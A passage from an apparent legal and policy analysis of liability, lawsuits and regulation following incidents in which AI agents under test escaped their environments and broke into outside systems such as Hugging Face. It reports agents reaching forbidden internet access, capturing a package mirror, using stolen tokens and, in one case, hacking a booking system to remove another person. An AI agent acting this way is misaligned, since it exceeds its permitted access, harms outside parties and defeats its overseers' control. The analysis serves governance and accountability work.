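The July intrusion had no user. If the agent is a tool and the person using it is the one who gains access, the obvious candidate for the party that gained access is the operator that set the task and ran the machines.

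### Intent when nobody ordered a break-in

To win a hacking claim, a plaintiff must identify the operator and also prove intent or knowledge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular all believed their tests were isolated. In Anthropic's worst case, the model's reasoning identified the target as real, but no person had recognised this. A court that treats the model as a tool can't easily treat that reasoning as the company's knowledge.

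English law has the same difficulty. HSF Kramer explains that section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires intent to secure access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers someone who causes an unauthorised act, and for some harm recklessness is enough, meaning the person consciously took a risk. But the recklessness concerns the damage the act might do, and the person must still have known that the act was unauthorised. That is hard to prove against an engineer who didn't know the agent had left the test.

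A company that restarts a test after learning that its agents have escaped is in a weaker legal position than one that had no warning. OpenAI had seen forbidden internet access in May and a captured package mirror on 5 July. It then closed the routes it knew about, which it could offer as evidence that it didn't want the agents to get out. If liability depends on what staff knew, companies have an unwelcome incentive to leave their logs unread, because reading them increases their legal risk.

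Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a complaint that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed against OpenAI in California on 29 September under the state's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). It cites a state law, in effect since January 2026, under which a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

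The law LASST cites removes one defence, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and OpenAI can still dispute causation and foreseeability. LASST may also have trouble showing that it is entitled to sue, because the CDAFA gives that right to the owner or lessee of the affected computer. Hugging Face could bring a stronger claim but has chosen not to sue.

### Negligence and shared responsibility

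A negligence claim avoids the question of intent. The victim has to show that the operator owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused the loss. American courts sometimes weigh a precaution with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which leaving it out is negligent if

B < P × L

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose checking whether a test machine can reach the internet costs $1,000, and skipping the check creates a 1% chance of a break-in that would cost outsiders $500,000. The expected loss is $5,000, which is more than the cost of the check, so the operator should have checked. The figures are invented, but Anthropic has conceded that checking the connections could have prevented its incidents. For OpenAI, each escape before 8 July raised the probability of another,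 which increased the amount of care a court would expect.

In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability, which would make developers pay even if they had been careful. Without it, plaintiffs would have to prove poor testing, monitoring or safeguards while norms of good practice are still forming. Many American courts have also long rejected negligence claims for purely financial losses, and a platform's main losses may be staff time and the cost of replacing credentials.

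The EU's new product-liability directive, which starts to apply this month, won't help a platform much. It makes claiming for damage from defective software easier, but only for individuals, and it excludes property and data used purely for professional purposes.

Several companies may share the blame for one incident. In Anthropic's July cases, Anthropic supplied the model and Irregular supplied the environment. Their contract can decide which of them ultimately pays, but the victim did not sign it and can sue either. When a customer runs an agent through an API, the customer is the more natural defendant because it chose the task and gave the agent its tools. The developer could still be liable if it knew of a dangerous flaw in the model and did not disclose it.

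Legal responsibility may be a poor fit even for the person who gave the instruction. Axios describes an Australian user who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The user hadn't asked for a hack, and the developer hadn't chosen the target.

The EU AI Act divides duties among the provider of a model, the provider of a system built on it and the deployer that uses the system. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents widen the information gaps between these parties. The Act relies on providers to pass information along, which works badly when no single company has the full record.

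### What terms of service can add

A platform can use its terms of service to impose duties that statutes don't. It can require customers to identify their agents, keep logs for a year, report any access to another customer's account within a day and pay for cleanup. The appeals court in Amazon's case noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users after the ruling. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* suggests that companies may now rely on such terms more than on hacking law.

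Amazon's terms bind its customers, so Amazon might have to close the accounts of people trying to buy things to enforce a ban on Comet. Terms may not cover anonymous visitors. In 2024 a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim against the data company Bright Data because Meta's terms did not prohibit collecting public data while logged out.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, an electronic agent can form a contract on someone's behalf even if no person reviewed what it did. If a developer's agent opens an account during a test, the platform could therefore argue that the developer has agreed to its terms. The argument is weaker if the agent had escaped and the developer never meant it to deal with anyone.

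An agent that uses a stolen token does not accept the platform's terms, but its developer may already have a contract with the platform as a customer. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, as its message of 17 July shows. A reporting clause in their contract could have covered OpenAI's agents whichever account they used. Platforms have few AI developers as customers, so they could negotiate these clauses individually.

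The remedy is usually modest. A platform can close an account, but to recover damages it has to sue and prove its loss. A large code host can afford a lawsuit, but a volunteer-run registry generally can't.

#### The legal weight of robots.txt

Under recent rulings, robots.txt states the owner's wishes but has little legal force of its own. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had illegally circumvented an access control by ignoring the file. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to the lawn. This claim was separate from Ziff Davis's claims for copyright infringement.

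In Europe, a machine-readable statement can have legal effect because EU copyright law lets rights holders opt out of commercial text and data mining. An appeals court in Hamburg ruled against a photographer who had sued LAION, the maker of a large image dataset. One reason was that the opt-out on the website was written in ordinary prose, which software in 2021 could not reliably read. The court allowed a further appeal. The copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice commits developers to follow robots.txt when they crawl the web for training data.

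All of this concerns copying content, and neither ruling decides whether an agent may create an account or upload a package where robots.txt forbids it. A platform could still use the file as evidence. If a developer's logs show that its agent fetched robots.txt and then did what the file forbids, the developer will find it harder to argue that it didn't know the owner objected. If an agent merely overloads a site, the owner can sue under California law for interference with property, but must show that the traffic damaged or impaired its computers.

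### Government responses since July

#### Washington

Members of Congress introduced two bipartisan bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Buie-Moltz summarises both in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would require risk management, independent audits and incident reports. A kill switch would have helped only after someone noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI took eight days to notice it. Both bills lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it passes them first.

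The White House presented its own framework for overseeing advanced models to companies in early August but did not let them copy the document. Axios reported that the final version has no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. All the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July happened during testing.

#### The states

State attorneys general have moved faster by using existing laws. Fifteen of them, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, including the use of other accounts and services, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama followed with a subpoena, announced in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

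The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. It doesn't rest on SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. The state alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab faces.

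California is asking for an injunction, repayment of profits and $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the fines would total only $200,000, but they could be much larger if it counted each misled user instead. An injunction could matter more because it could set conditions for future tests.

The suit also involves a dispute over when OpenAI learned of the attack. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of it from Hugging Face. OpenAI's August report describes an internal alert on 19 July, after which OpenAI told Hugging Face. That difference could decide whether a report was late under any law whose deadline starts when a company learns of an incident.

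Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. OpenAI's answers to California's subpoenas included redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about security incidents. If those messages were the warnings, developers' lawyers have an example of such notices reaching a prosecutor.

#### The European Commission and the research exemption

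The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Among other things, it asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of and whether the incidents had affected any organisation based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies.

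The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exclusion appears to cover a security test of an unreleased model. According to people familiar with the matter, the Commission may answer that the incidents show the companies failed to assess risk during internal research.

Two details weaken the defence. First, the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent attacking a live company is operating outside the laboratory. However, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and the attack was unplanned. Second, the exclusion depends on which model was running. OpenAI's agents used GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an unreleased model, and Anthropic's used Claude Opus 4.7 in one case. If either named model was already on sale in the EU, its provider had continuing duties to assess its risks,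 which further testing might not suspend.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, the report would go to the AI Office under the Act, and the Office would decide whether to warn a platform.

### Four ways to make duties binding

Governments, platforms and developers could make coordination duties binding in several ways, which differ in whom they cover and who pays.

| Method | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Cost to small platforms | Cost to small developers |
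| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Everyone it covers, willing or not | A regulator or prosecutor, sometimes the victim | Low, since they mainly receive notices | High if it requires audits, low for a short notice |
| Contract | Those who sign | The other party | High, because they must negotiate and sue | Moderate, with different terms at every platform |
| Industry code | Companies that join | Other members, or a regulator if a company misleads the public | Low, but with little say in the rules | Moderate if large labs write the rules for themselves |
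| Shared incident body | Its members | The body, through membership rules | Low if membership is free | Low if fees rise with size |

Only a statute can bind a developer that has no relationship with the platform and doesn't want one. Statutes take years to pass, and their definitions can leave out the event that matters, as the one in SB 53 did. SB 53 also applies only to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. This threshold spares small companies, but it also exempts those that run capable agents on downloaded weights. Legislators could reserve audits for large developers and still require every operator to send a short notice, which requires little more than the time to write it.

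Timothy Laseter, a professor of practice at the University of Virginia, warns in Buie-Moltz's article that companies may hide problems if reporting them automatically brings punishment. His colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, which combine incentives for companies to report with consequences for those that don't. Similarly, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. A reporting law for agents could reduce fines for companies that report promptly and still let the victim claim its losses.

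Arnold and Llerena also suggest reducing the burden by letting companies send a bare notice first and the details later, report lesser events periodically, and combine or anonymise their reports. These ideas suit a government that wants to learn about risks, but not a platform, which can't act on an anonymous summary that arrives at the end of the quarter. A law would need a separate duty to notify the victim, with its own deadline.

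Contracts can be in place within weeks, but the number needed grows quickly. If each of 10 developers signed a contract with each of 50 platforms, they would need 500 contracts. If they all joined a shared body instead, 60 membership agreements would be enough. Small platforms would gain most from this, since they could use the body's standard terms without hiring a lawyer.

An industry code is weaker because a company can decline to join, as Meta did with the EU's code. But a company's public promises can have legal force. California's claim that OpenAI misled people rests largely on what the company had told the public about its safeguards. The risk is that lawyers will respond by advising companies to promise less.

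A shared incident body could forward notices, keep emergency contacts and turn one developer's report into a warning for many platforms. It would need money and round-the-clock staff, and members would have to trust it with evidence of their own failures. If developers paid for it in proportion to their size, volunteer registries could join for free. Membership alone wouldn't compel a company to report, so a statute or contract would still have to require it.
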